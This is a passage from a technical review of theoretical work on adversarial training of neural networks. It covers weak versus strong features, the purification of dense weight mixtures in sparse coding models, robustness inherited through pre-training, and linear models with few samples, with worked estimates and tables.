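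Li and Li make this precise with a lemma from earlier work on ensembles. For q = 3, it implies that the strong feature could grow first only if its coefficient in these sums started at least about 15/8 times as large as the weak feature's. The coefficient that matters for each feature is the largest among many filters. These maxima start at similar values, so such a large initial gap is unlikely.

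The strong feature does not catch up later. Once the weak patches push some filter past the threshold ϱ, that filter's slope is 1 and B grows at a steady rate. The correct output then reaches log d within about (log d)/η steps, ignoring constants and the number of classes. At its growth rate during this period, A would need about √d/η steps, up to logarithmic factors, to grow by even a constant factor. When the correct output reaches log d, the remaining error probability s is at most of order 1/d, and training almost stops. The weak coefficient ends at order log d, while the strong one stays near its starting size, of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors.

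With an activation exponent of q = 4, the strong patch would count 2⁴ = 16 against 15 for the weak feature, and clean training would no longer favour the weak one. Li and Li avoid this by requiring the density condition to hold at an exponent no smaller than q. With an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is 1 for every positive input, the rates would be 2 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one. Both would grow steadily, so the strong feature would not stay near its starting size. The weak feature would still dominate, but less completely than in the theorem.

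### How the attack stops one feature and not the other

During adversarial training, the attack removes part of each patch's signal before the network learns from it. Li and Li approximate the early updates by

A ← A + c · A^(q−1) · Σ_strong α^q (1 − a)^q

B ← B + c · B^(q−1) · Σ_weak β^q (1 − b)^q

where a and b are the fractions of the strong and the weak signal that the attack removes:

a = min{ ε/α, κ·Σₛ Aₛ^q }

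b = min{ ε/β, κ·Σₛ Bₛ^q }

The sums run over the filters of the class, and κ is proportional to the attack's step size η̃, up to logarithmic factors.

At first all the coefficients are tiny, so a and b are close to zero and training proceeds almost as it does on clean inputs. The weak feature grows faster. But the attack follows the gradient of the network's output, whose component along v grows as the filters learn v. When the sum of the Bₛ^q reaches the order of 1/η̃, the attack erases the weak signal from the training inputs. The factor 1 − b falls to about zero, and B stops growing. If the attack overshoots, the filter's input becomes negative, where the activation is flat, so the patch still contributes no update.

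For the strong feature, the fraction removed can never exceed ε/α, which is below 1. Even at that limit the patch contributes

α^q (1 − ε/α)^q = (α − ε)^q

which is the remaining signal raised to the power q. The loss on the perturbed inputs also stays high, because the erased weak patches do little to identify the class, and so A keeps growing. It finally reaches order log d, just as B does in clean training.

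Li and Li give the final size of B as about d^(−c₀), where the attack's step size is η̃ = d^(c₀) for some c₀ between 0 and 1. Their stopping condition suggests the slower rate d^(−c₀/3) for q = 3, because it bounds B³ rather than B. B tends to zero as d grows at either rate, so the discrepancy does not change the direction of the result.

These simplified equations leave out that the attack also subtracts some of v from the strong patches and some of u from the weak ones. The full equations in Li and Li's appendix include both terms, and the first can make B shrink rather than just stop growing.

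### The simulation

Li and Li ran both kinds of training on artificial data with two classes and 16 patches of 100 numbers each. Every input had one strong patch with α = 2 and fifteen weak patches with β = 1, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate. The budget was 1.2, which leaves a signal of 0.8 for the strong feature and −0.2 for the weak one. They used 100 training inputs, 100 filters per class, an attack step size of 1,000 and 1,000 passes through the training set.

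The weak coefficients dominated throughout clean training. In adversarial training, the network mainly learned weak features until about epoch 150. It reached perfect clean test accuracy in that period, but its robust accuracy was zero. After that, the weak coefficients grew more slowly, while the strong coefficients and robust accuracy began to rise. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent, so those accuracy values apply only to that attack.

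Clean accuracy can be perfect while the attack is already suppressing the weak feature, and the simulation's settings, in which ϱ is 1, suggest why. Without noise, the attack erases a weak patch when the cubes of the weak coefficients sum to β/η̃, or 0.001. A single filter reaches this sum at B = 0.1, only about four times the largest starting value. The correct output on a clean input is then about 15 × 0.1³/3 = 0.005. This is far too small to reduce the loss much, but the prediction is correct as long as this output exceeds the other class's.

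The strong feature's growth factor also falls, from 2³ = 8 to 0.8³ (about 0.5), once the attack on it reaches full strength. The feature still grows, but about sixteen times more slowly than it would on clean inputs with the same coefficient.

The simulation agrees with the predicted sequence but does not meet all the theorem's conditions. The budget is 60% of α, while the theorem requires it to be far below α. The attack's step size is 1,000, which exceeds d = 100, while the proof uses a step size of d raised to a power less than 1. The initial weights are a tenth of the size required by the theory. Li and Li report only one set of parameters, so the simulation does not show how the switch depends on the budget.

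### If the attack had full strength from the start

A rough calculation, which is not in Li and Li's paper, gives some idea of this dependence. Suppose that the attack removes the full ε from the signal in every patch at every step, and ignore its effect on all other coordinates. With q = 3, the growth factors in the simulated data become (2 − ε)³ for the strong feature and 15(1 − ε)³ for the weak one, or zero once ε exceeds 1. The strong feature grows faster when

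2 − ε > 15^(1/3) · (1 − ε)

The cube root of 15 is about 2.47, so this requires ε to be above 0.47/1.47, or about 0.32.

| ε | Growth factor, strong feature | Growth factor, weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.32 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

On this estimate, the network switches from the weak feature to the strong one well before the budget ε reaches β = 1. At ε = 0.5 the adversary can remove only half of each weak patch's signal, but the strong feature already grows faster, and the activation then increases the difference. The shrinkage rule for linear models would instead keep a coordinate of strength 1 until ε reached 1. In the network, the remaining signal affects how fast each feature is learned, and a moderate difference in speed can leave the slower feature almost unlearned.

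The estimate of 0.32 is only a heuristic and should not be taken as a prediction for the fast gradient sign method. That method uses its full budget from the start, but it also changes all the coordinates that carry no feature. When the weights are small and random, those changes could outweigh the signal and switch many filters off.

### Assumptions that carry the proof

The density condition is restrictive. With q = 3, it requires α/β to be smaller than the cube root of the number of weak patches per strong patch. For fifteen weak patches and one strong one, this limits the ratio to about 2.5. If α were ten times β, each strong patch would require more than 1,000 weak ones. If an input had four patches of strength 1.5 and 10,000 of strength 0.05, the sums of cubes would be 13.5 and 1.25, and clean training would learn the strong feature first. Li and Li's detailed assumptions fix the number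 of patches as d grows, so "far larger" can only mean larger by a suitable constant.

The data model also repeats the same weak vector in every weak patch of a class. Each filter scans all the patches, so the fifteen small contributions add up in one coefficient. If each weak patch held a different vector, every weak coefficient would grow with a factor of 1, compared with 8 for the strong one. The theorem therefore applies to a texture that recurs across an image, but not to many unrelated weak clues.

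Because the two features are orthogonal, Li and Li can write a separate growth equation for each. They also place each feature on its own coordinate axis, so an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the feature's strength by at most ε. If a feature vector were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, the same attack could change its strength by 10ε, and ε = 0.2 would be enough to erase a strong feature with α = 2.

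Li and Li state without proof that their results extend easily to other ℓp norms with p of at least 2. The claim is doubtful for a single ℓ2 budget covering the whole input. In the simulated data, erasing the fifteen weak patches takes a perturbation of length √15, or about 3.9, whereas erasing the strong patch takes one of length 2. The strong feature would therefore be easier to remove, and the density condition guarantees that this always holds. The extension seems to require a separate budget for each patch.

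The proof also assumes that the strengths α and β stay close to their averages, so the adversary cannot erase a strong feature from any training input. With small initial weights, the filters begin on the curved part of the activation, where the sums of cubes determine which feature grows first. With the one-step attack, Li and Li can write the perturbed input explicitly, which they could not do for the exact worst perturbation.

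Noise has almost no effect on the outcome. Li and Li state that when the number of training inputs is polynomial in d, each filter's overlap with the noise in any training patch stays at order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, throughout training. The network therefore cannot memorise individual inputs. Li and Li (2025), the published version of their 2023 paper on robust overfitting, reaches the opposite result for a network that does memorise.

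The proof is much more detailed for clean training than for adversarial training. In the adversarial case, the appendix derives the perturbed inputs and the general update equations, but justifies most of the later steps by their resemblance to the clean case. That resemblance is not obvious, because the perturbed inputs change with the weights and mix the two features. The two-phase mechanism is plausible and the simulation supports it, but the proof leaves more steps to the reader than the theorem's formal statement suggests.

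### Fragility without weak features

Clean training can produce a fragile network even when the data contain no weak features. In the same talk, Li describes a result with Pan, Lyu and Jian Li for data in k clusters, with several clusters per class and orthogonal cluster centres of length about √d. A two-layer ReLU network with a separate neuron for each cluster could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of order √d. Gradient descent instead makes every neuron of a class approximately proportional to the sum of that class's cluster centres. The trained network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) reduce its robust accuracy to nearly zero.

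If the training labels identify the cluster as well as the class, clean training learns the cluster centres separately and the network becomes more robust. The fragility in this model comes from how the network combines strong features, so replacing weak features with strong ones could not fix it.

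## The purification view: removing small dense parts from features already learned

As in Li's cluster example, the fragility that Allen-Zhu and Li study comes from how a network combines strong features. In their sparse coding model, clean training aligns many neurons almost exactly with one dictionary vector each, and these vectors are robust features. But clean training also adds a dense mixture of these vectors to each neuron, which makes the network fragile. The mixture hardly affects the output on clean inputs, but a small perturbation aimed at it can flip the prediction until adversarial training removes most of the mixture.

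### The sparse coding model

In the model x = Mz + ξ, the dictionary vectors M₁, …, M_d are the columns of M. They are orthonormal, so the projection of x onto Mⱼ equals zⱼ plus noise. The coefficients zⱼ are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Each coefficient is either zero or has magnitude between 1/√k and 1. Its magnitude is close to 1/√k with probability of order k/d and equals 1 with probability of order 1/d. An input therefore has about k nonzero coefficients, and Mz has length about 1.

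The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients:

y = sign(S), where S = Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ

The weights aⱼ are fixed and similar in size. The calculations below set each one to 1 or −1, which makes the typical size of S about 1. Every dictionary vector then has the same influence on the label, so the data contain no weak features of the kind Li and Li (2024) study.

The noise ξ has two parts. One is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ/√d in each coordinate. Its length is about σ, which can be any constant, so the noise may be longer than the signal. The other part adds an independent spike of size at most k^(−0.501) to each zⱼ. This is slightly below k^(−0.5), the size of the smallest active coefficient. The theorems about robust networks hold with both kinds of noise, and the theorems about fragile networks hold even without noise.

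In the numerical examples below, d is 10,000 and k is 27, which is about d^0.36, so an input has about 27 active coefficients, most of them near 1/√27, or 0.19.

### Why the classifier needs a threshold

Without noise, a linear classifier can compute S exactly by summing the projections of x with weights aⱼ, so it has perfect clean accuracy. But an adversary can shift all d projections by ε/√d against the label, a perturbation of length ε that changes the score by ε√d. A typical input is misclassified when ε is about 1/√d, or 0.01, which is one per cent of the input's length. Allen-Zhu and Li state that no linear classifier can withstand perturbations of this order.

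Noise also lowers the linear classifier's clean accuracy, because the projections of the Gaussian noise add up to a random term with standard deviation σ. If S is roughly normal with standard deviation 1, the classifier is right about 75% of the time for σ = 1 and 60% for σ = 3.

A better classifier ignores every projection smaller than 1/(2√k), which is 0.096 in the example. With σ = 1, the noise in one projection has standard deviation 0.01, and the largest of 10,000 such values is about 0.04. The threshold therefore removes the noise from inactive coordinates and keeps the active ones. It also limits the adversary, because small changes to inactive coordinates no longer affect the score. A perturbation of length ε on the k active coordinates can shift the score by at most ε√k, compared with ε√d for the linear classifier.

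The table treats S as a standard normal variable and leaves out the noise.

| ε | Robust accuracy, linear classifier | Robust accuracy, with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 92% |
| 0.05 | below 0.001% | 79% |

The classifier with a threshold withstands attacks with any budget far below 1/√k. Allen-Zhu and Li call this radius optimal. An adversary with a budget of order 1/√k can change S itself by about 1, so no classifier can do much better.

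A ReLU network can build the threshold from pairs of neurons of the form

ReLU(Mⱼ·x − b) − ReLU(−Mⱼ·x − b)

where b is the bias. The pair outputs zero as long as the projection is smaller than b in either direction. The bias has to lie between the noise and the signal. If b were 0.02, noise alone would switch on hundreds of the 10,000 pairs, and if it were above 0.19, most active features would have no effect.

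In the proof, the gap between noise and signal can be very narrow. The spikes can be as large as k^(−0.501), the bias stops growing at k^(−0.5001), and the smallest signal is k^(−0.5). For k = 27, these values are 0.1918, 0.1924 and 0.1925. The largest allowed spike falls to half the size of the smallest signal only when k reaches 2^1000. The theorem does not require spikes this large, but with these exponents it describes the limit of large k and gives no usable bound at realistic sizes.

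### How neurons come to specialise

Allen-Zhu and Li train a network with slightly more than d neurons. Each neuron has the paired form above, with its own weight vector wᵢ in place of Mⱼ. Training starts from small random weights, and each neuron's overlaps wᵢ·Mⱼ with the d dictionary vectors are initially normal variables with mean zero.

The largest of d normal variables is usually about √(2 log d) standard deviations, or 4.3 for d = 10,000. A single overlap exceeds this value with a probability of about 1 in 56,000. With 10,000 neurons, fewer than one in five dictionary vectors would have a neuron with such a large overlap, so the network needs more neurons than dictionary vectors. With enough neurons, each Mⱼ has at least one "lucky" neuron. This neuron's overlap with Mⱼ is slightly above the usual maximum and has the same sign as aⱼ, and none of its other overlaps is unusually large.

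One step of clean training changes an overlap by about

η · E[ s · y · zⱼ · 1(neuron i is active) ]

where η is the learning rate, s is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong class, and the last factor is 1 if the neuron's input exceeds the bias in either direction and 0 otherwise. The bias starts just above the reach of an ordinary overlap. When |zⱼ| = 1, a neuron that is lucky for Mⱼ gets past the bias, so its activity depends on zⱼ, and its overlap grows at a rate of order η/d. For other neurons, zⱼ has little effect on whether they are active. Their overlaps with Mⱼ grow more slowly, by a factor that falls to about k/d, up to logarithms.

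During this phase, the bias grows faster than the ordinary overlaps but more slowly than the lucky ones. A lucky neuron therefore keeps responding to its own feature, while other features activate it less and less. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to winning a lottery, because the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature. Classification accuracy stays near 50% throughout because the weights are still tiny.

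In the next phase, the loss falls and the lucky neurons keep their features. At the end, every neuron overlaps strongly with at most a constant number of dictionary vectors, and on the order of d neurons overlap strongly with exactly one.

### How the dense mixture forms

A neuron that has specialised in M₁ is active whenever z₁ is, which happens on a share of inputs of order k/d. On each of these inputs, gradient descent adds a small multiple of y·x to the neuron's weights. The noise averages out, but y·zⱼ has a non-zero average for every j, because every coefficient contributes to the label. A coefficient zⱼ decides the sign of S with a probability of order |zⱼ|, so the average of y·zⱼ is of the order of the mean of zⱼ², which is 1/d.

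The neuron's own feature therefore grows at a rate of order 1/d. Any other feature grows only on the inputs where the neuron is active, at a rate of order (k/d)·(1/d). The ratio of the two rates is k/d, which gives, up to scale and sign,

w ≈ M₁ + (k/d) · Σⱼ≠₁ aⱼMⱼ

The sum on the right is the dense mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that its average coefficient is k/d up to a factor of d^c, where c is a small constant. In the example each coefficient is about 0.0027, and the mixture has length 0.0027 × √10,000 = 0.27, compared with 1 for the main feature.

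On a clean input the mixture adds (k/d)·S to the neuron's input, typically 0.0027. This is tiny next to the neuron's response of 0.19 to its own feature, and it has the same sign as the label. Clean training therefore has no reason to remove the mixture. But a perturbation of length ε spread evenly over all the dictionary vectors changes the same term by

(k/d) · ε√d = εk/√d

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.027, ten times the clean value, although the perturbation has only a tenth of the input's length.

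Ilyas and colleagues would call the direction Σ aⱼMⱼ a non-robust feature, even though it is a sum of robust ones. An active coefficient has a signal strength of at least 0.19, while a typical input's projection onto the unit vector in this dense direction is only |S|/√d, or 0.01. The projection predicts the label on clean data, at least weakly, but an adversary with a budget above 0.01 can reverse its sign.

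Gradient descent adds the dense direction Σ aⱼMⱼ even when σ is large and a linear classifier along it is often wrong. In that case, the network reduces its loss mainly by learning individual dictionary vectors, which let it filter out the noise. But each update depends only on whether a direction correlates with the label at the current weights, and the dense direction always does because y·S = |S| is never negative. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the mixtures appear even if clean training starts from the pure dictionary vectors. Correlations between features do not cause them, because the dictionary vectors are orthogonal.

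### What the ℓ2 theorems state

Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorems for k = d^0.36 and perturbations bounded in ℓ2 norm. The results hold with high probability as d grows, if the number of training inputs is polynomial in d. In the exponents, c is again a small constant.

After about d^1.01/η steps of clean training, the clean error is close to zero, but the robust error is close to 1 for every budget ε of at least k^(−(0.5 + 10c)). The adversary can fool the network on almost every input by moving x by ε along a single direction, Σ aⱼMⱼ, against the label. This perturbation does not depend on the trained weights, so it also works on networks trained from other random starts. Allen-Zhu and Li offer this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Overfitting does not explain the result, which holds with unlimited data, with a penalty on large weights, and after a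 number of steps larger than any polynomial in d.

Adversarial training then starts from the clean-trained network, with a perturbation budget of at most k^(−(0.5 + c)). After about k^(2 + c)/η steps, the network classifies almost all inputs correctly under the attack used in training. If that attack is the fast gradient method, the robust error against every perturbation within the budget is also close to zero. The sum of the squared changes to the weights is a vanishing fraction of the sum of the squared weights.

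Both theorems apply to budgets between the two limits. For these budgets, adversarial training raises robust accuracy from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while hardly changing the weights. It is also much shorter than clean training, taking about 730 steps in the example for every 11,000 clean steps, ignoring constants and the small exponent c.

For this model, the theorems support Allen-Zhu and Li's view that the network does not learn new features during adversarial training. After clean training, a typical neuron's weights are nearly orthogonal to their random starting values, and adversarial training then barely changes their direction. The network therefore learns its features in the clean phase.

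A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why the mixture shrinks. On a clean input, the signal along the dense direction is about 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the fast gradient method applied to the clean-trained network puts about four fifths of its perturbation along that direction, which changes the signal to 0.01 − 0.08 = −0.07. Each update therefore subtracts from the mixture about seven times as fast as clean training would add to it. As the mixture shrinks, the gradient points more towards the active features, and the subtraction slows down. On this estimate, the mixture settles at about a fourteenth of its former size, which is too small to matter at this ε.

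### When the mixture is dangerous

The theorems leave open how the fragility depends on k, but the sizes above give a simple estimate. About k neurons are active on a typical input, and the dense perturbation shifts each of them by εk/√d. Their total shift is εk²/√d. The prediction depends on a sum of typical size 1, so it flips when ε is about

√d / k²

In the example this is 100/729, or 0.14. Without mixtures, the network would fail near 1/√k, or 0.19. Between 0.14 and 0.19, the dense perturbation flips a typical prediction of the clean-trained network, but a purified network still has some margin.

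This danger zone exists only if its lower limit, √d/k², is below its upper limit, 1/√k, which simplifies to k > d^(1/3). For d = 10,000, k must exceed about 22. With fewer active features, clean training still produces mixtures, but an adversary does better by attacking the active features directly.

| k | Length of the mixture, k/√d | Dense attack succeeds near √d/k² | Pure features fail near 1/√k |
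|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

As k approaches √d, the danger zone widens, and its lower limit approaches the 1/√d at which a linear classifier fails. But the mixture also becomes nearly as long as the feature, so removing it is no longer a small change. Purification is a small change with a decisive effect only if k is well above d^(1/3) and well below √d.

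The general assumptions in the appendix of Allen-Zhu and Li cap k at d^((1 − c₀)/2), just below √d, where c₀ is a small constant. The estimate suggests that the ℓ2 result on fragility also needs k to be at least about d^(1/3). The exponent 0.36 in the stated theorems is only just above 1/3. With k = d^0.36, the two ends of the danger zone differ by a factor of d^0.04, which is about 1.4 for d = 10,000 and would reach ten only at d = 10^25.

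The effect is therefore much weaker at realistic sizes than in the theorems, where error rates are nearly 0 and nearly 1. In the example, an attack that combines the dense direction with the active features flips a typical prediction with a perturbation of size about 0.11. If we again treat S as a standard normal variable, robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is about 36% for the clean-trained network and 60% for one with pure features.

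### The ℓ∞ version

Under an ℓ∞ budget the adversary can change every coordinate by the full ε, which makes dense mixtures more dangerous. If each dictionary vector is a coordinate axis, the perturbation shifts each mixture by (k/d)·dε = kε and the sum over all k active neurons by k²ε, so the label flips near ε = 1/k². An attack on the active features alone shifts the sum by only kε, so it needs a budget near 1/k. The danger zone between these two budgets now exists for every k above 1.

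This agrees with the ℓ∞ theorem, which covers values of k from a very small power of d up to d^0.399. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a clean-trained network fails at a perturbation budget of about 1/k², while an adversarially trained one withstands a budget of about 1/k^1.75. For k = 27, these budgets are 0.0014 and 0.0031. The estimate of 1/k, or 0.037, suggests that pure features could withstand perturbations about ten times larger than the theorem guarantees.

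The theorem requires that no dictionary vector be spread over many coordinates. Otherwise an ℓ∞ attack could erase the active features, as it could in Li and Li's 2024 model.

### Why simpler models cannot be purified

The linear classifier fails because it cannot ignore small projections. Allen-Zhu and Li extend this to the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation to very wide networks. It assumes that the hidden weights barely move from their random starting values, so the network's output is linear in the weight changes. For the network studied here, the resulting model is

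p(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ·x) · gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) depends on whether the neuron with random weights wᵢ is active, and training can choose only the vectors vᵢ. The model is not linear in x, but its thresholds apply to random directions instead of the dictionary vectors.

The lower bound covers noise-free data that has the coordinate axes as its dictionary and that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. For any number of neurons polynomial in d, there is a constant c > 0 such that, with k = d^c and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/k^100, every choice of the vᵢ has a robust error of at least about one half, which is no better than guessing. Because the bound applies to every model of this form, no training method can do better, including adversarial training. The same holds for polynomials of constant degree.

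The budget of 1/k^100 is larger than its exponent suggests, because k = d^c for a very small c in this theorem. The plain linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ budgets well below 1/d, so the bound can hold only if 1/k^100 is at least of order 1/d, which limits c to about 0.01. With c = 0.01, even k = 2 would require d = 2^100. The theorem therefore separates the two kinds of model in principle, but at values of d far beyond those of any real data set.

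Microsoft Research's plain-language summary of the work relates this result to a wider dispute about model complexity. Some researchers think the complexity of neural networks causes adversarial examples, since a very flexible model can fit the data in needlessly complicated ways. Others think only complex models can be robust. The kernel bound supports the second view for sparse data, but the theorem on clean training shows that complexity is not enough, because the same ReLU network is fragile until adversarial training removes its mixtures.

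### What the proof fixes by hand

Training adjusts only the hidden weights. The output weights all stay at 1, so the sign of each aⱼ has to appear in the hidden weights. All neurons share one bias, which a schedule raises to k^(−0.5001). Allen-Zhu and Li say their analysis extends to learned biases if the spikes in the noise are large enough, but they omit this case because it would greatly complicate the proofs.

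The bias schedule matters most for the positive result, because a robust classifier needs a threshold between noise and signal, and the schedule supplies one. The theorem shows that adversarial training removes the small dense parts of the weights once a suitable threshold is in place, but not that training would find the threshold. The schedule strengthens the negative result, because clean training produces a fragile network even with a well-chosen bias.

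The adversarial phase starts from a clean-trained network, whereas in practice adversarial training usually starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the starting point made little difference to accuracy in their image experiments. They chose the clean start so that they could compare each neuron before and after adversarial training. Two networks trained separately could differ in ways unrelated to robustness, such as which neuron learns which feature. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid learning the mixtures, but do not prove it. The claim that adversarial training makes only small changes therefore applies to the two-stage procedure.

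The dense mixture depends on the data model as much as on the training procedure. It arises because every dictionary vector affects the label by a similar amount. If the label depended on only 100 of the 10,000 vectors, then by the argument above the mixtures would contain only those 100, and an ℓ2 attack on each mixture would be ten times weaker. The coefficients zⱼ are also independent in this model, whereas features of real images tend to occur together.

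Allen-Zhu and Li regard both sparse data and gradient descent as in some sense necessary for the effect. A pure network also minimises the clean training loss, so the loss alone does not explain the fragility. For some non-sparse data, such as well-behaved mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, clean training directly gives the best robust accuracy, as it does for two Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 budget. Allen-Zhu and Li call their work provisional and note that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so the fragile part of a real network's weights may not be simply dense.

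### Purified solutions and pre-training

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a similar sparse coding model and ask which networks have nearly the lowest possible loss. They ignore how the network reaches its weights, which avoids most of the choices about training. Each neuron outputs its input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise.

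In this setting, how far an ℓ2 attack can shift the output depends on which features the active neurons contain. If each neuron contains a single feature, the attack can use only the k active features, and it can shift the output by about ε√k. If each neuron contains m features, the attack can also use the m − 1 inactive features in each active neuron, and the shift grows to about ε√(mk). With k = 27 and m = 10, the shift is about 16ε instead of 5ε.

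Many networks reach nearly the lowest clean loss, including ones with mixed neurons. But Xing and colleagues prove that if a network has nearly the lowest adversarial loss, almost all of its neurons contain exactly one feature, and its clean loss is also close to the minimum. The result applies to budgets somewhat below 1/√(mk).

The argument depends on features being inactive most of the time. Xing and colleagues point out that if all features were always active, purification would bring no benefit, because every neuron would be active on every input and the adversary could attack all the features whether or not the neurons mixed them. The argument therefore does not apply to the data models with one strong coordinate and many weak ones, where every feature is active in every input.

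Their mixed neurons also differ from those of Allen-Zhu and Li. All the features within a neuron have coefficients of similar size, and m must be far smaller than d/k. A neuron with one large coefficient and thousands of tiny ones falls outside the theorem. In both papers, adversarial training favours neurons with a single feature, but only Allen-Zhu and Li show that the change from clean training can be small.

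Xing and colleagues apply the idea to pre-training, in which a network learns its hidden layers on one task and then trains only its output layer on another. If the hidden neurons are already pure and the new data share the same dictionary, clean training of the output layer is enough to make the network robust. They extend the analysis to contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise whether two inputs are views of the same object. In this setting, mixed neurons reduce robustness mainly on pairs of different objects. In a simulation with d = 1,000 and k = 10, the adversarial loss on such pairs rose from 0.83 with one feature per neuron to 0.99 with ten, while the clean loss stayed at 0.74.

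They tested this inheritance of robustness on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, using projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the results of training a new output layer on top of fixed hidden layers.

| Training of the hidden layers | Training of the output layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
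| Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

Most of the robustness evidently comes from the hidden layers, as the purification account predicts. But the selection account predicts the same, since hidden layers that detect only strong features would also pass on their robustness. When the hidden layers came from adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 10.8%, or 18.5% with contrastive pre-training. The theory assumes that both tasks share one dictionary, but the dictionaries for these two data sets may not overlap enough.

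## Linear models with few samples: when adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

The purification theorems, like the shrinkage rule, assume plenty of training data. With fewer training inputs than coordinates, a linear classifier can separate the training set using noise alone, and adversarial training can then produce a less robust classifier than clean training. Clarysse and colleagues prove this for attacks that weaken only the signal, and find similar behaviour on small image datasets.

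### One signal coordinate and an attack aimed at it

In this model, the first coordinate of an input equals ys, where s is the signal strength. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate therefore makes no errors, even under attack, if the attack budget is below s. The number of training inputs, n, is smaller than d − 1.

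The directed attack changes only the first coordinate, by at most ε. It represents damage to only the object in a picture, such as a shadow that falls on a bird but not on its background.

With unlimited data, training would put no weight on the noise coordinates at any budget below s, so any harm from adversarial training in this model comes from the small sample.

### Why the noise gains weight

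Gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the direction with the largest smallest margin on the perturbed training set. Write w₁ for the weight on the signal and b for the length of the vector of noise weights, with w₁² + b² = 1. The attack subtracts εw₁ from every margin, so the best achievable smallest margin is

w₁(s − ε) + bγ

where γ is the largest margin that a weight vector of length 1 can reach on the training set using only the noise coordinates. This sum is largest when w₁ and b are in the ratio of s − ε to γ. The signal gets weight in proportion to its remaining strength, and the noise in proportion to how well it separates the training inputs.

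The size of γ follows from the geometry of high dimensions. The noise vectors of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, and each has length about σ√d. Multiply each by its label and add them up. The sum has length about σ√(dn), and its product with any one of the labelled noise vectors is about σ²d. Dividing the second by the first gives

γ ≈ σ√(d/n)

On a new input the noise weights contribute only a random term with standard deviation bσ, while an attack with budget ε_test leaves a signal term of w₁(s − ε_test). Hence

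robust error = Φ( −(s − ε_test)(s − ε) / (σγ) )

The training budget ε appears only in the factor s − ε. Increasing ε shrinks this factor and leaves γ unchanged, so the model puts less weight on the signal relative to the noise. Robust error therefore rises with ε for every test budget below s, including ε_test = 0, which gives clean error.

This agrees with the theorem of Clarysse and colleagues, who write r for the distance 2s between the classes and give the robust error as Φ(−(r/2 − ε)/φ), with φ = σγ/(r/2 − ε_test). (The bounds on φ in the theorem contain σ only once, although γ is itself proportional to σ, so they match this expression only at σ = 1, the default in the simulations.)

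A classifier with all its weight on the first coordinate would also separate the perturbed training set. Gradient descent does not converge to it, because putting some weight on the noise increases the smallest margin. The harm therefore comes from which of the many separating classifiers the algorithm reaches. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies this more generally. It identifies which kind of regularisation suits a given set of perturbations in a linear model, and shows that the optimisation algorithm or the architecture can significantly affect robustness.

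### A worked example

The simulations of Clarysse and colleagues use s = 6, σ = 1, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test budget of 4. The noise margin γ is then about √(999/50), or 4.47. Clean training gives a robust error of Φ(−2 × 6/4.47), or about 0.4%. Adversarial training with the same budget as the test gives Φ(−2 × 2/4.47), or about 19%.

| Training budget ε | Signal weight divided by length of noise weights | Clean error | Robust error at test budget 4 |
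|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | below 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.12 | below 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.89 | below 0.001% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.003% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% | 33% |

These figures use a typical value of γ, which varies with the training sample. The theorem's bounds place γ between about 3.1 and 5.9 with probability at least 95%. In that range, robust error is at most 2% after clean training and at least 10% after adversarial training with budget 4, so the comparison does not depend on an unlucky sample.

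Clarysse and colleagues trained on five random datasets with these settings, for up to ten million passes because convergence is slow. They measured robust error exactly on a million test inputs. The gap in robust error between the two kinds of training stayed close to the theorem's lower bound.

They explain the result by splitting robust error into clean error and susceptibility, which is the share of inputs whose predicted class the attack can change. They argue that adversarial training lowers susceptibility but raises clean error by more. The formula gives a different breakdown for the example above. Clean error reaches only 0.4% at a training budget of 4, while susceptibility rises from 0.4% to about 19% because many correctly classified inputs are now too close to the boundary.

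Their appendix allows for both patterns. Susceptibility rises while the classifier is close to the correct one and falls once the classifier hardly uses the signal. With s = 3 and a test budget of 2.5, the formula gives a susceptibility of 37% after clean training, 40% at a training budget of 1 and 21% at 2.5. Robust error rises throughout, from 37% to 48%.

### Why more data removes the effect

The noise margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because one weight vector has to fit the noise of more inputs as n grows. The next table gives the formula's results for d = 10,000 and a training budget of 4.5, with s, σ and the test budget unchanged.

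| Training inputs n | Noise margin γ | Robust error, clean training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 20% | 42% |
| 200 | 7.1 | 4.5% | 34% |
| 500 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | below 0.01% | 17% |
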